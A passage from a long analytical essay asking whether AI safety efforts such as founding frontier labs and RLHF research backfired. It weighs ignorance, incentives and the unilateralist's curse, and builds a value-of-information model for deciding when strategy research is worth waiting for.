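Landau-Taylor and Ngo could accept all of this and still object to counting cases, because actions differ enormously in the size of their effects. If 99 actions each lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points and one raises it by 2 points, only 1 percent of the actions backfire, but all 100 together raise the risk by about 1 point. If the founding of OpenAI was like that one action, its harm could outweigh the good done by many useful research centres.

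This reply is strong and has some historical support. Ngo calls the launch of ChatGPT "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI", and none of the helpful actions in the table has clearly had as large an effect. The reply also means that people who concentrate on the famous labs are not simply making a sampling mistake, since they may be looking at the cases that account for most of the total effect.

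But very large successes could also outweigh many failures. Sempere thought a success rate of 30 to 40 percent might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big wins. If the government institutes or the first AI laws one day help stop a dangerous system, their effect could be far larger than anything visible now.

The reply also makes the whole argument depend on one chain of companies. Informed people disagree about how much those companies sped up AI and whether they made it more dangerous. One commenter on *What just happened?* thanked Ngo for the history but wanted somebody to estimate the harm from the race in numbers "instead of just vibes". Without such an estimate, the famous cases are good evidence that a very large backfire is possible, but we can't infer much from them about how likely the next one is.

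People who want to avoid the next backfire should look hardest at actions that could have very large effects, such as starting a frontier lab or persuading a government to build AGI. Budget size is a poor guide to which actions those are. The Singularity Institute, for example, was tiny when Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel.

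## Lack of knowledge or bad incentives?

More study can prevent a backfire only if the people involved would have acted differently had they known more. People who have looked back on the field disagree about whether more knowledge would have changed what was done, so they recommend different remedies.

### Bad at strategy

Wei Dai, who criticized MIRI's plan to build a safe AI early on, blames people's general weakness at strategy and philosophy, and complained that Richard Ngo's history gave this too little weight. Dai's main example, MIRI, is useful because it had far less money and prestige at stake than the AI companies. If Dai is right about MIRI's plan, people can stick to a bad strategy for years without a financial incentive.

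Holden Karnofsky's case fits both Ngo's and Dai's explanations. Karnofsky heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 but did not take them seriously for years. He later explained that the most important fact about MIRI, for him, had been its lack of endorsements from people with relevant expertise. Ngo says that after Karnofsky changed his mind, he repeated the mistake by giving most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI safety to prestigious institutions. People normally rely on experts when they lack knowledge themselves, so this may have been an honest error of judgement. But it also associated a young funder with respected people and institutions, so it may have been deference to status.

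### Money, prestige, power and fear

Ngo uses "pessimization" to describe people's tendency to bring about the opposite of their stated goals. In *What just happened?* he also offers a cause. He thinks money, prestige and closeness to power distorted the reasoning of alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that fear kept others from pointing this out.

The future could go in so many ways that someone who wants a particular job can nearly always find a scenario in which taking it helps. In Ngo's simplified account, such justifications came to depend on one another: Dario Amodei's larger models were supposed to help with RLHF, and RLHF was supposed to help with the hard parts of alignment. Hardly anyone publicly questioned these links, so people came to regard RLHF, and then Amodei's scaling, as central examples of caring about alignment. If each link independently had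 an even chance of holding, the larger models would have had only a one-in-four chance of helping with the hard parts of alignment, but they would have advanced capabilities either way.

Some of Ngo's best evidence is about himself. While writing the history, he reread a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of whether to criticise the AGI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did this because he feared alienating OpenAI. He had read the criticism, so his vote did not come from ignorance of it.

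Money can also silence people who understand the problem well. A former member of OpenAI's alignment team has described agreements under which departing employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI took steps to undo the agreements only after they became public.

Both ignorance and incentives contributed to DeepMind's press guidance on existential risk. In a comment on *What just happened?*, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalls that the company told researchers to call talk of such risk alarmism from science fiction, then turn to AI's uses in health and climate. Changing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. The resistance came mainly from middle managers, who wanted to avoid controversy and did not know enough about AI to see that AGI might arrive soon or be unsafe.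 Better information might have persuaded the managers, but researchers who already knew better needed permission to speak.

### Ordinary failure

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* (2025) replies to Ngo's earlier writing on pessimization. It argues that campaigners fail for familiar reasons, which a special word only obscures. Sometimes they lose, and because they work close to the people causing a problem, they look responsible when it gets worse, even if it would have got worse without them. Sometimes they are wrong, and in some fields one large mistake can cancel out much good work. Opportunists may also adopt a popular cause for their own ends, as some businessmen did with AI safety, according to the post.

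The post mainly objects that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes. Suppose campaigners trying to stop an oil refinery on a wetland ally with people who care about carbon emissions, people who love the countryside and neighbours who dislike noise. They may need all of these allies to win. But when a company later proposes a solar farm, the countryside lovers may fight it. Allying with them was still not a careless error, because the campaigners might have lost the wetland without them.

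A fair assessment would compare a movement with whatever would have existed in its place. For AI safety, the post's guess is a community of optimistic futurists who would hardly have noticed the risks. This is plausible for the movement as a whole, since few others were discussing the subject in the early 2000s. The comparison is much less useful for judging a single decision, because people could have warned about AI without founding OpenAI, and could have founded OpenAI without bidding against DeepMind for staff.

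Ngo accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that people could use the word to demoralise anyone who tries something and fails. He also said it should count against the concept if he could not specify its mechanisms more precisely. He compared it with "Moloch", Scott Alexander's name for the forces that lead groups into outcomes none of their members want. One can explain each such case separately, but they may still have something in common.

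Another commenter suggested telling the explanations apart by whether errors in reasoning only add noise to people's beliefs or push them away from the truth in a particular direction. The commenter thought the second kind was seldom stronger than people's tendency to move toward the truth, and concluded that most movements that backfired had been unlucky. If that were so for AI safety, its mistakes should show no consistent direction, with some reducing people's money and influence and others increasing them.

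Most of the best-known mistakes brought people closer to power, including founding labs, funding them, joining them and making their models larger. The main exception is MIRI's years of secret theory. This pattern supports Ngo's view, but less than it first appears to, because mistakes that bring in money and influence are also the ones people notice.

### A problem with no good options

A commenter on the first part of Ngo's history offered an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have been foolish or corrupt. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak. Drawing attention to AGI was also bound to make some people race towards it. Some of them would not believe the warnings, and others would believe them but decide that winning the race was the best way to influence the outcome. If so, the commenter wrote, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake,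 because there may have been no practical way to achieve a much better balance between progress on capabilities and progress on alignment.

There are good reasons to believe the first part. A company can measure capabilities by test scores and revenue, and can try again after most failures. Alignment is harder to measure and brings in less money. The warning also made two claims, that AI will be enormously powerful and that its makers may be unable to control it, and the first is easier to grasp. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* likewise blames the field for underestimating how many people would take in only the first claim.

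This explains why other people built AI after hearing the warnings, but it does less to explain why people who believed both halves built it themselves. One commenter on *What just happened?* argued that if everyone concerned about safety had refused to work on capabilities, alignment would now be further along for AI of any given ability. In that world, most of Anthropic's staff might be doing alignment research, whereas the commenter estimated that about 90 percent worked on capabilities. Someone replied that alignment is probably still ahead of where it would be had the field never existed. Both could be right, since the field may have helped, but much less than it could have.

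### When incentives change what people believe

Jan Kulveit doubts that the people in this history can be neatly divided into those who did not know and those who did not care. Kulveit is a researcher at ACS, the Prague group that kept its ideas about improving language models to itself. In a comment on *What just happened?*, he wrote that people do not cleanly separate their desires from their beliefs. Hardly anyone decides to help kill everybody for a lot of money. Instead, their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid job looks harmless or even helpful. Kulveit calls the result an "epistemic distortion field". He thinks intelligence is no protection, because clever people produce cleverer justifications.

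If he is right, a founder can sincerely hold a belief that they would not hold if their salary were different, so their sincerity is little evidence that incentives haven't shaped it. This also harms other people who rely on the founder's judgement. More research may not help, because the same pressures can affect which questions researchers choose and which answers they find convincing.

Some people resist bad incentives. One commenter replied that a capabilities job might pay ten times as much, but that staying alive was worth more than a few million dollars. Kulveit agreed that a few dozen people he knew could reason like this sensibly. He thought most others did it only by letting fear of disaster suppress everything else they wanted, which he considered unhealthy and bad for research. He would rather change the incentives than ask people to keep sacrificing themselves. Ngo was content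 to focus on the few people who could resist, because he thought a small group with high standards could grow quickly.

Readers can check for biased reasoning, without guessing at anyone's motives, by asking whether a person applies the same standard to claims about benefits and harms. Another commenter described a kind of "accounting fraud" in which people who speed up AI take credit for its benefits but say that the harms would have happened anyway. A researcher at a lab might say, for example, that a rival would soon have released the same chatbot, but that nobody else would have made it as polite.

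Treating capabilities and safety research differently is not always dishonest. Companies have stronger commercial reasons to improve their products than to study distant dangers, so a capabilities researcher may really be easier to replace than a safety researcher. But this argument holds only for safety work that companies would not pay for. It does not apply to making chatbots polite, for example, because politeness helps sell them.

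A self-serving motive doesn't make an argument false. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay against racing China to AGI, mentions that the tobacco and oil industries found creative arguments against regulation. It sets aside whether AI companies are doing the same and argues that the race would be suicidal whatever the companies' motives. It is usually better to address the argument first, because outsiders can examine an argument much more easily than a motive.

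### The unilateralist's curse

Good motives and reasonable judgement can also produce a bad result when many people are able to act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents, any of whom could do something with large effects on all the others. Every agent cares only about the common good, and each judges for itself whether the action would help. The paper shows that somebody will then act more often than is best, because one agent is enough, and that agent will be whoever judges the action most favourably. It calls this problem the unilateralist's curse.

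Suppose ten people could each carry out a harmful plan, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

Study reduces the risk, but not enough. If it halves everyone's chance of error to 5 percent, the chance that somebody acts is still 40 percent. To lower the group's risk to the 10 percent posed by a single person, each of the ten would need an error rate of about 1 percent. Requiring agreement reduces the risk much more. If nobody may act without one other person's support, the original 65 percent falls to 26 percent. If six of the ten must agree, it falls to about 1 in 7,000.

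These figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently. Elon Musk and Sam Altman read the same book about superintelligence and discussed the plan for OpenAI together, so their errors were probably related. If all ten people shared every error, the chance that someone acts would be only 10 percent, but a vote would not reduce it. A joint decision therefore helps most when it includes people who have learned about the subject in different ways and have different things to lose.

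Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. It would sometimes hold back a person who was right before everyone else, but it need not stop anyone from disagreeing. For example, Ben Hoffman could publish an objection to OpenAI without imposing a new AI lab on the rest of the world, while OpenAI's founders could not test their view without starting one.

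The founding of OpenAI fits the model fairly well, since its founders did not need the consent of the many people who thought it was a bad idea. But the model assumes that every agent cares only about the common good, which may not have been true of the founders. By 2017 Greg Brockman was asking in his journal how he could make a billion dollars, though that does not show what he wanted when OpenAI was founded in 2015.

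### Three tests

The history of a decision can help to separate these explanations. If the people deciding lacked only an argument, then either nobody had stated the main objection beforehand or they hadn't heard it, and they should have changed course once they could see the effects. People with strong incentives to continue may hear the objection in time and carry on.

The table applies the questions to the cases in this history. The Future of Humanity Institute is left out because it studied the race without entering it.

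| Case | Stated beforehand? | Heard? | Changed course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding DeepMind | Partly. Shane Legg predicted in 2009 that safety theory would lag behind. | Yes. Legg was a founder. | Partly. The founders spent years trying to regain independence from Google, but kept building. |
| Founding OpenAI | Partly. A model of the race existed, but direct criticism came days after the launch. | Yes, about three weeks after the launch. | Partly. OpenAI became less open and promised to avoid a final race, but kept competing. |
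| Open Philanthropy's grant | Yes, more than a year before. | Yes. The funder listed Alexander's essay among its sources. | Unclear. The money was already spent, and Karnofsky still defended the grant in 2023. |
| RLHF research | Partly. Oliver Habryka remembers warning of its commercial value before ChatGPT, but not before the work began. | Probably. Habryka recalls that Christiano doubted the effect would be so large. | Mixed. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for government, while Christiano defended the work. |
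| Founding Anthropic | Yes. Critics had made the same objection to OpenAI. | Yes. Anthropic discussed the danger in 2023. | In both directions. It dropped its promise to pause, then delayed a model. |
| *Situational Awareness* | Yes. Legg warned in 2011 that alarmed governments might start an arms race. | Unclear. | No sign of it, though the effect on policy is also uncertain. |
| MIRI's plan | Yes. Dai objected from 2004. | Very likely. | Yes, slowly, and mainly because the research had failed. |

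In four of the seven cases, the people responsible clearly knew of the main objection, and in two more they probably did. This is strong evidence that people had thought of the dangers. In 2010, for example, people were already saying that safety-minded labs might race each other, so a research institute set up then to study that risk would mostly have rediscovered what they were saying.

However, hearing an objection is different from knowing that it is right. Alexander's objection relied partly on a sudden leap in AI's abilities that has not happened so far, and Hoffman expected the labs' methods to stall. A sensible person could have heard both and gone ahead. The founders lacked a good estimate of how much the objections mattered. They did not know how much harder DeepMind would work with a rival behind it, or how much a chatbot's manners would be worth. Nobody could have known some of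 this at the time, but the founders could easily have asked people at DeepMind how they would respond to a new competitor.

OpenAI's founders also heard the criticism late, after they had announced the lab, raised salaries and hired staff away from their rivals. The essay would have been much easier to act on a month earlier, but its author did not know about the plan then.

The last column is the best evidence for bad incentives. MIRI had the least money to lose and changed course most completely, while the companies had the most to lose and often gave up little when they changed. OpenAI's retreat from openness, for example, also kept its research from competitors. DeepMind's attempt to leave Google is a better sign of sincerity, because it took years and put the company's funding at risk.

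But MIRI also received the clearest evidence, because its own staff could see that its research had failed. The companies built products that hundreds of millions of people chose to use, and nobody could observe what would have happened if they hadn't. An honest founder might still believe that the decision was right. The record therefore shows that missing arguments were seldom the main problem, but not how much of the rest was self-interest and how much was reasonable disagreement.

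### A remedy for each cause

If Dai is right, the natural remedy is better study, with more open criticism than the field has usually had. Study works best when it supplies a missing fact before anyone has committed money or reputation. The ordinary-failure view also supports study, but of particular risks rather than grand strategy. For example, a group planning a campaign would ask which allies might use its message for their own ends, or which single error could undo the rest of its work.

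Public accountability fits Ngo's account. In *What just happened?* he asks people who make important decisions to publish the beliefs those decisions depend on, and to admit it when they turn out to be wrong. He wants them to do this in their own names, because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. Ngo argues that if Amodei had said publicly that he intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities, employees could have responded when the company began to do so. In August 2026, he noted that no employee had publicly resigned over the change. Jacob Coxon resigned the next month and accused the company of racing.

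Anthropic's safety policy shows the limits of this remedy. The company published a promise to pause, so everyone could see when it withdrew the promise. Critics objected at length but had no way to make it reconsider. Who is watching also matters. Habryka has argued that an organisation that answers to the whole public will be judged by the crudest standards and learn to say nothing, while one that answers only to a few friends may never hear that it has gone wrong. He prefers a small group of trusted judges who work in the open.

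Ngo would go further and treat any argument from hard-to-check counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for instance by criticising an employer. One commenter objected that this would require too much conformity and rule out many good plans, and thought people would do better to reason as honestly as they can and accept that some will fool themselves. Another commenter was as worried as Ngo about self-deception but drew nearly the opposite lesson, and wanted people to rely more on standard methods such as economics, because others can check the work. This second commenter has a point, since people can also choose whichever virtues permit what they want to do.

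If incentives change beliefs, the best protection is to form beliefs before the incentives arrive, or to take advice from people without those incentives. In his exchange with Ngo, Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, warns that staff at AI companies may exaggerate the good their employer does, and suggests discussing job offers with thoughtful people who work elsewhere. He thinks anyone trying to improve the world is very unlikely to do best by speeding up a favourite developer. He considers independent testers, government institutes and the companies' own safety teams substantially better choices.

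Independent advisers can be hard to fund. ACS struggled to raise money for years, and an outside group can't advise anyone without funding. Independence from the labs also doesn't guarantee a good plan, as MIRI's history shows. Funders who want honest advice would have to pay for it before they know whether they will like it.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to make decisions jointly, and so is the view that warnings about AI were bound to help capabilities more than alignment. But a vote is enough only when people share a goal and disagree about the facts. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thinks the AI safety community made predictable mistakes by being too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. He argues that foreseeing such problems is not enough to prevent them, because they result from social dilemmas, in which each party gains by going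 ahead although all would be better off if everyone held back. Companies in that position can agree on every fact and still race, so they need an agreement that each can trust the others to keep.

*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* describes an agreement that the leading labs might have signed. An independent body would test their models against a common threshold. Once a model crossed it, every signatory would stop training or releasing substantially stronger ones until they had met safety conditions fixed in advance. No company could weaken the threshold without public notice and the others' consent. The labs' actual promises were not coordinated in this way. OpenAI's depended on how close a rival was to building AGI, while Google DeepMind could count the existence of similar, poorly protected models as a reason to think its own release added little risk.

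Such an agreement needs people with enough power to demand it, and the field probably lacked them, according to the same post. If safety-minded staff need to be half of a lab to win a dispute but are only 5% of it, they will lose even if they have integrity. The post suggests a pledge for lab employees that takes effect only when enough of them have signed, so nobody has to risk their career alone. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a joint threat to leave can be, though they used it to bring back the chief executive the board had fired.

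## How much the record raises the value of further research

People in several of these cases knew the main objection to their plan and went ahead anyway. The more often that happens, the less a new study is worth, however many past actions backfired. A simple model can show how the two effects compare. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates from the real history.

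### A perfect study

Suppose a group must decide whether to take some action, such as starting a lab. The action has a probability p of backfiring, which brings a loss of L. Otherwise it brings a gain of G. G and L measure the difference from what would have happened without the action, so not acting yields 0, and what rivals would do is already accounted for.

Without any study, acting has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L). If G and L are both 100, the cut-off is 0.5, so at p = 0.3 the group should act, with an expected value of 70 − 30 = 40.

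Suppose the group could learn from a study, instantly and for free, whether the action would backfire. The group would then act only when the action was sound, and could expect 70. The study is worth the difference, 30, which equals pL, the expected loss it prevents.

At p = 0.7, the best choice without a study is not to act, which yields 0. A perfect study would let the group act in the 30 percent of cases where acting is sound, so the study is again worth 30. This time its value is (1 − p)G, the gain the group would otherwise have missed. The value of perfect information is therefore the smaller of pL and (1 − p)G.

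As p rises, pL grows and (1 − p)G shrinks. The value of further research peaks where the two are equal, at p = G/(G + L). At that point, the group has no reason to prefer acting to not acting. The table uses G = L = 100.

| Chance of a backfire | Value of acting without study | Best choice without study | Value of a perfect study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80 | Act | 10 |
| 0.3 | 40 | Act | 30 |
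| 0.5 | 0 | Either | 50 |
| 0.7 | −40 | Don't act | 30 |
| 0.9 | −80 | Don't act | 10 |

Someone who reads the history of the AI labs and moves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.3 should be willing to pay three times as much for a study. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.9 should be willing to pay only a fifth as much, because the history has nearly settled the question. Once the value of research has peaked, each further backfire strengthens the case against acting more than the case for study. A critic who thinks safety-minded labs almost always backfire has little use for research into whether to start another one.

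The peak comes at a lower p if backfires do more damage than sound actions do good. With G = 100 and L = 900, it comes at p = 0.1. At p = 0.3, acting is worth −200, and even a perfect study is worth only 70. Many people would say that L exceeds G for frontier labs, since a backfire could contribute to human extinction. But the labs' founders thought they might prevent extinction, so they would make G very large too.

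### A study that takes time and may go unheeded

Real research misses some backfires, often fails to persuade anyone, and takes time. Let s be the share of backfires it detects, h the chance that the group heeds a warning, and c the share of the gain that the group loses by waiting for the result.

Suppose p is low enough that the group would act by default. Research prevents a loss only if the action would have backfired, the researchers notice and the group listens, so it saves hspL on average. If the action is sound, the group still takes it, but late, which costs c(1 − p)G on average. Leaving aside false alarms and the price of the research, its net value is:

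hspL − c(1 − p)G

Suppose G = L = 100, p = 0.3, s = 0.5 and c = 0.1. A perfect study would save 30. A study that detects half of the backfires would save 15, but this falls to 3 if the group heeds only one warning in five. Waiting loses a tenth of 70, or 7, so the research has a net value of −4 and the group would do better to act at once. If the group heeds four warnings in five, the saving is 12 and the net value is +5. The research breaks even when the group heeds about 47 percent of warnings.

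The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Net value if h = 0.2 | Net value if h = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | +5 |
| Backfires are rarer (p = 0.1) | −8 | −5 |
| Research detects less (s = 0.2) | −5.8 | −2.2 |
| Research detects more (s = 0.8) | −2.2 | +12.2 |
| Waiting costs less (c = 0.02) | +1.6 | +10.6 |
| Waiting costs more (c = 0.3) | −18 | −9 |
| Backfires do more damage (L = 200) | −1 | +17 |

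Detection (s) and heeding (h) are multiplied together, so improving the weaker one helps most. For a group that heeds only a fifth of warnings, raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 1.8. Raising h from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 9, five times as much, even if the research doesn't improve.

The formula slightly understates the value of research because it assumes that a delayed backfire does as much damage as a prompt one. If waiting also reduces the damage from backfires that still happen by a tenth, the two results improve to −1.3 and +6.8.

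False alarms matter more. If the researchers wrongly advise against a tenth of sound actions, and the group follows their advice 80 percent of the time, it gives up about 5 in expected gains, which cancels the whole benefit. Listening to researchers therefore makes a group better off only if they are usually right.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding AI regulation, describes what may be a false alarm. He reports that some people warned ControlAI of "downside risks" and advised it to concentrate on current issues instead. It went ahead, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and won the support of 112 of them. Alfour concludes that the warnings were wrong. This is evidence that lawmakers will listen to talk of extinction, but we don't yet know what they will do about it, which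 has always been the main worry about alarming governments.

### Thresholds in medicine and chemical testing

Doctors have used a similar model for decades. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), explains the method, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor who can't run any more tests should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above a threshold set by the harms and benefits of treatment. When an imperfect test is available, there are two thresholds. The test is useful only if the probability of disease falls between them, because below the lower one even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one even a negative result would not justify withholding it.

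The same reasoning applies to a group that always follows its researchers. If the researchers detect half of all backfires, wrongly condemn a tenth of sound actions and take no time, the research is worth doing only when p is between about 17 and 64 percent, again with G = L = 100. Below that range, false alarms forgo more gain than the research prevents in losses. Above it, the group should not act even if the researchers approve, because they miss too many backfires. If waiting also reduces the gain by a tenth, the range narrows to about 28 to 62 percent.

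Doctors' judgements often differ widely from the calculation. According to the estimates de Rooij and colleagues collected, doctors should treat one form of tuberculosis when its probability is above 2 or 3 percent, but most said they would not treat it below 20 to 50 percent. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to a death they cause by unnecessary treatment than to one they allow by withholding treatment. For the same reason, people who agree on every probability in an AI decision could disagree about whether to act.

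The threshold also falls when a patient is in danger. In one reviewed study of patients with HIV, clinicians would treat an unstable hospital patient for tuberculosis at a probability of 3.4 percent, compared with about 80 percent for a stable one. Jaan Tallinn reasoned similarly in 2011 when he compared the danger from AI to a terminal disease. But a dying patient is a reason to act on thin evidence only if the treatment is unlikely to make things worse, and critics of the labs dispute that.

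A modelled example from toxicology shows that delay can make a precise test worth less than a quick one. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical. One takes a year and costs $5,000, and the other takes five years, costs $5 million and is much more precise. The paper first considers a regulator who cannot act without firm evidence. In its main scenario, if delay is ignored, the precise test is worth $36.7 billion to this regulator and the quick test $31.4 billion. Once delay is counted, the precise test is worth $23.1 billion and the quick test $28.9 billion.

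They then imagined a regulator who weighs costs against benefits and can act on what is already known. For this regulator, waiting five years for a test was worse than running no test, because people stayed exposed to the chemical in the meantime. The first regulator could never lose by waiting, because it wouldn't have acted sooner anyway. The same asymmetry exists in AI strategy, where a study delays a founder who is ready to sign a lease but hardly delays someone who had no plans to act.

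Hagiwara and colleagues also found that waiting for the precise test was most likely to be worthwhile when the risk was neither very low nor very high. This fits the peak in the simpler model.

### What the cases suggest about the inputs

The historical record is least informative about p. Even if half of the well-known actions backfired, the true share could be between about 10 and 50 percent, depending on how much more likely actions are to become well known if they backfire. Across that range, the value of a perfect study in the first table varies from 10 to 50.

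In all seven cases, somebody had stated the main objection, at least in part, before the action or early on. This is weaker evidence about s than it may seem, because a researcher who listed every possible objection to every plan would detect all the backfires but also condemn all the sound actions. Without a record of the warnings that proved wrong, nobody can estimate how well researchers tell the two apart.

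Even in hindsight, people disagree about what was detectable. In the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one participant thought somebody might have predicted, well before MIRI tried to solve alignment, that the problem would be too hard for it, since the mind is complex and nobody knew what values are or how intelligence works. But the participant was not sure these reasons could have justified confidence at the time.

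The record on h looks discouraging. Founders and funders who knew the objections usually changed something but kept going. OpenAI's response to Scott Alexander's essay is a good example. The court papers conceal who sent Elon Musk the link to it in January 2016, but a commenter on *What just happened?* who looked through documents from the lawsuit says it was Demis Hassabis. If so, the warning came from the head of the rival OpenAI had just set out to beat, which gave Musk and his colleagues an obvious reason to discount it, whatever its merits. They might have listened more closely to someone with nothing to gain.

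However, a list of backfires is bound to make people look less willing to heed warnings than they are, because it leaves out the plans they dropped after being warned. If 100 plans would all backfire, and researchers detect the danger in 50 of them, and the planners heed 80 percent of those warnings, then 40 plans never happen. Of the 60 backfires left to record, 50 were unforeseen and 10 followed an ignored warning. Every warning in the record was therefore ignored, although planners heeded most of the warnings they received. The ACS researchers who kept their ideas for better language models to themselves may be one of the missing cases.

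The value of c depends partly on how fast AI is changing. METR, a testing group, measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold a year. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the January 2026 update put the more recent pace at roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the tasks AI can complete become ten times as long over a one-year study and about 1.8 times as long over a three-month study.

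These measurements are rough, since METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. They also don't directly measure how much is lost by waiting. If an opportunity lasts two years and loses value steadily, waiting for a ten-week study loses about a tenth of the gain, and waiting for a one-year study loses half. But if the action would mainly add to the race, the world may lose nothing by waiting. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay in November 2026, so even a company in a close race can lose little from a short wait.

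Fast progress also makes findings go out of date, as Anthropic found with its longer safety studies.

The record may raise the value of research much less than it first seems to, because the same stories that make backfire look more likely also make people look less likely to heed warnings. Suppose a reader first thinks that 10 percent of actions backfire and that people heed 80 percent of warnings. With the other inputs as before, research is worth −5. After reading the history, the reader changes these estimates to 30 percent and 20 percent, and the value of research rises only to −4. Waiting for a study is still a slightly bad idea, even though actions now look far more dangerous.

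### Can people at desks find the answers?

When Rozendal and colleagues published their case for strategy research in 2019, one experienced reader agreed that people knew too little but doubted that they would learn much from this kind of research. The reader believed that researchers had already learned most of what they could about reducing existential risk without detailed facts or practical experience. Many more crucial considerations probably remained to be found, in the reader's view, but they were either intractable or required close knowledge of a particular organisation or government. The reader also argued that if more of this research were very valuable, groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute should have had more specific successes to show from the previous five years.

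The critic preferred smaller projects with a clear end, such as gathering better data on AI's inputs and outputs, drawing up a list of milestones for forecasters, or interviewing American officials about how they understood AI. The critic could think of between 10 and 100 such projects and would have paid for the answers. The best way to settle bigger uncertainties would probably look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton working out the laws of motion.

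One author replied that research with no facts in it would be useless, but that a modest amount of data could support a lot of strategy, and that this work had barely begun. Research had, after all, produced the idea of existential risk. Another author thought that good company strategies also rest on plenty of research by employees and consultants. But groups trying to prevent a catastrophe have no equivalent of company profits to show them whether a strategy is working.

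That last point supports the critic's case at least as much as the authors'. People who get no feedback can go on producing bad strategy for years. Rozendal and colleagues had admitted in their article that a strategy project is hard to judge even after it is finished, because its effects are difficult to trace.

The critic's proposed test was whether the authors could produce valuable strategy research within a few years. One author hoped they would, but warned that foundational work might need longer. Convergence's own later list of open questions still included some of the most basic ones, so seven years on, the evidence favours the critic, though not decisively.

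The critic's view can't be entirely right, since researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute needed little more than game theory to describe the danger of an AI race. But OpenAI's founders could not have used that model to predict how DeepMind in particular would respond to a rival.

### Research that does damage

Strategy research can also do harm, and two of the most influential works on AI strategy, *Superintelligence* and *Situational Awareness*, may have done some. The risk was that they drew powerful people's attention to dangerous AI, though neither explained how to build it. One commenter on the 2019 article considered drawing such attention the main way strategy research could make matters worse.

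In the model, this risk is one more expected loss to subtract from the value of research. If research is worth +5, a 5 percent chance that it causes a loss of 100 cancels that value.

Keeping research private lowers this risk but creates others. Wei Dai commented on the article that a fair amount of strategy discussion was reportedly happening in private documents at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. Dai was not part of it and wondered whether outsiders should start a public discussion, since groups that work in different ways have different blind spots. One reply favoured partly independent teams that share some of what they learn. That arrangement seems sensible, because a private discussion at a lab would include the people with the most to gain from a convenient answer and exclude many who might correct them.

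The commenter who had called public strategy research harmful did not object to publishing results. When one of the article's authors cited Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* as good public work, the commenter replied that no public discussion had led to it. A private process can produce something safe to publish, but outsiders have trouble judging that process. Another commenter, who saw few outstanding results anywhere, suspected that the private research was either not happening or failing.

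### Leaving the field to the careless

The other common objection is that if careful people stop to think, someone else will build the AI in the meantime, as a participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argued.

This objection fits into the model without a new term, because G and L already measure the difference from what would otherwise happen. Suppose a careless company would soon do most of the same damage. Then a backfire by the careful group adds less damage, and L might be 40 instead of 100. Even if the group heeds 80 percent of warnings, research is worth −2.2 instead of +5, and the group should act without waiting for it.

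The objection holds if its facts are right, but someone has to research how far behind the careless rival is and whether it would slow down if the careful group did. A group that uses the objection to avoid answering these questions has assumed its conclusion. The objection is also much weaker if the rivals agree to wait together.

### One irreversible step or strategy in general

Research on whether to take a particular step has a client, unlike strategy research funded in the hope that someone will use it. A board about to approve a merger, or a funder about to give a lab its first large grant, can say in advance what it wants to know, how long it will wait and which findings would stop it. All of this can raise h and keep c small.

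Such a study is most useful when the step is hard to undo. If people can easily reverse a mistake, L is small, and they may learn more from a limited trial than from a report. Nobody could undo the founding of OpenAI once hundreds of people worked there. By contrast, a campaigner can interview ten officials before launching a campaign and change the message if they react badly. Rozendal and colleagues had warned that interacting with the world could be risky in a field where so little is known. One of them later conceded to the critic that they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting with", since talking to officials to learn carries little risk.

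A good question for such interviews, raised by a participant in another online discussion, is whether anyone can convince powerful people of AI risk without mainly causing them to put more into the AI race. The answer may well differ between a senator, a general and a technology investor, which is a reason to ask about one campaign at a time.

One clear advantage of general strategy research is that nobody needs to wait for it. Suppose the next ten years bring 20 decisions like the one in the model, and a research programme has a 5 percent chance of bearing on each, so that on average it bears on one. Because nobody commissioned the research, suppose also that it detects a fifth of backfires and people heed a fifth of its warnings. It then saves 1.2 on average, compared with the net value of 5 from a well-heeded study of a single step.

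That may still be worth the money, because research is cheap compared with a decision about a frontier lab, which can now involve billions of dollars. This supports paying for some general research even at poor odds, but the next dollar may achieve less than the first. According to *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, whose author worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, even most very talented people would find it hard to contribute directly to AI strategy in the near term. If too few people can do the work, more money will mostly pay for weaker research, with a lower s and more false alarms.

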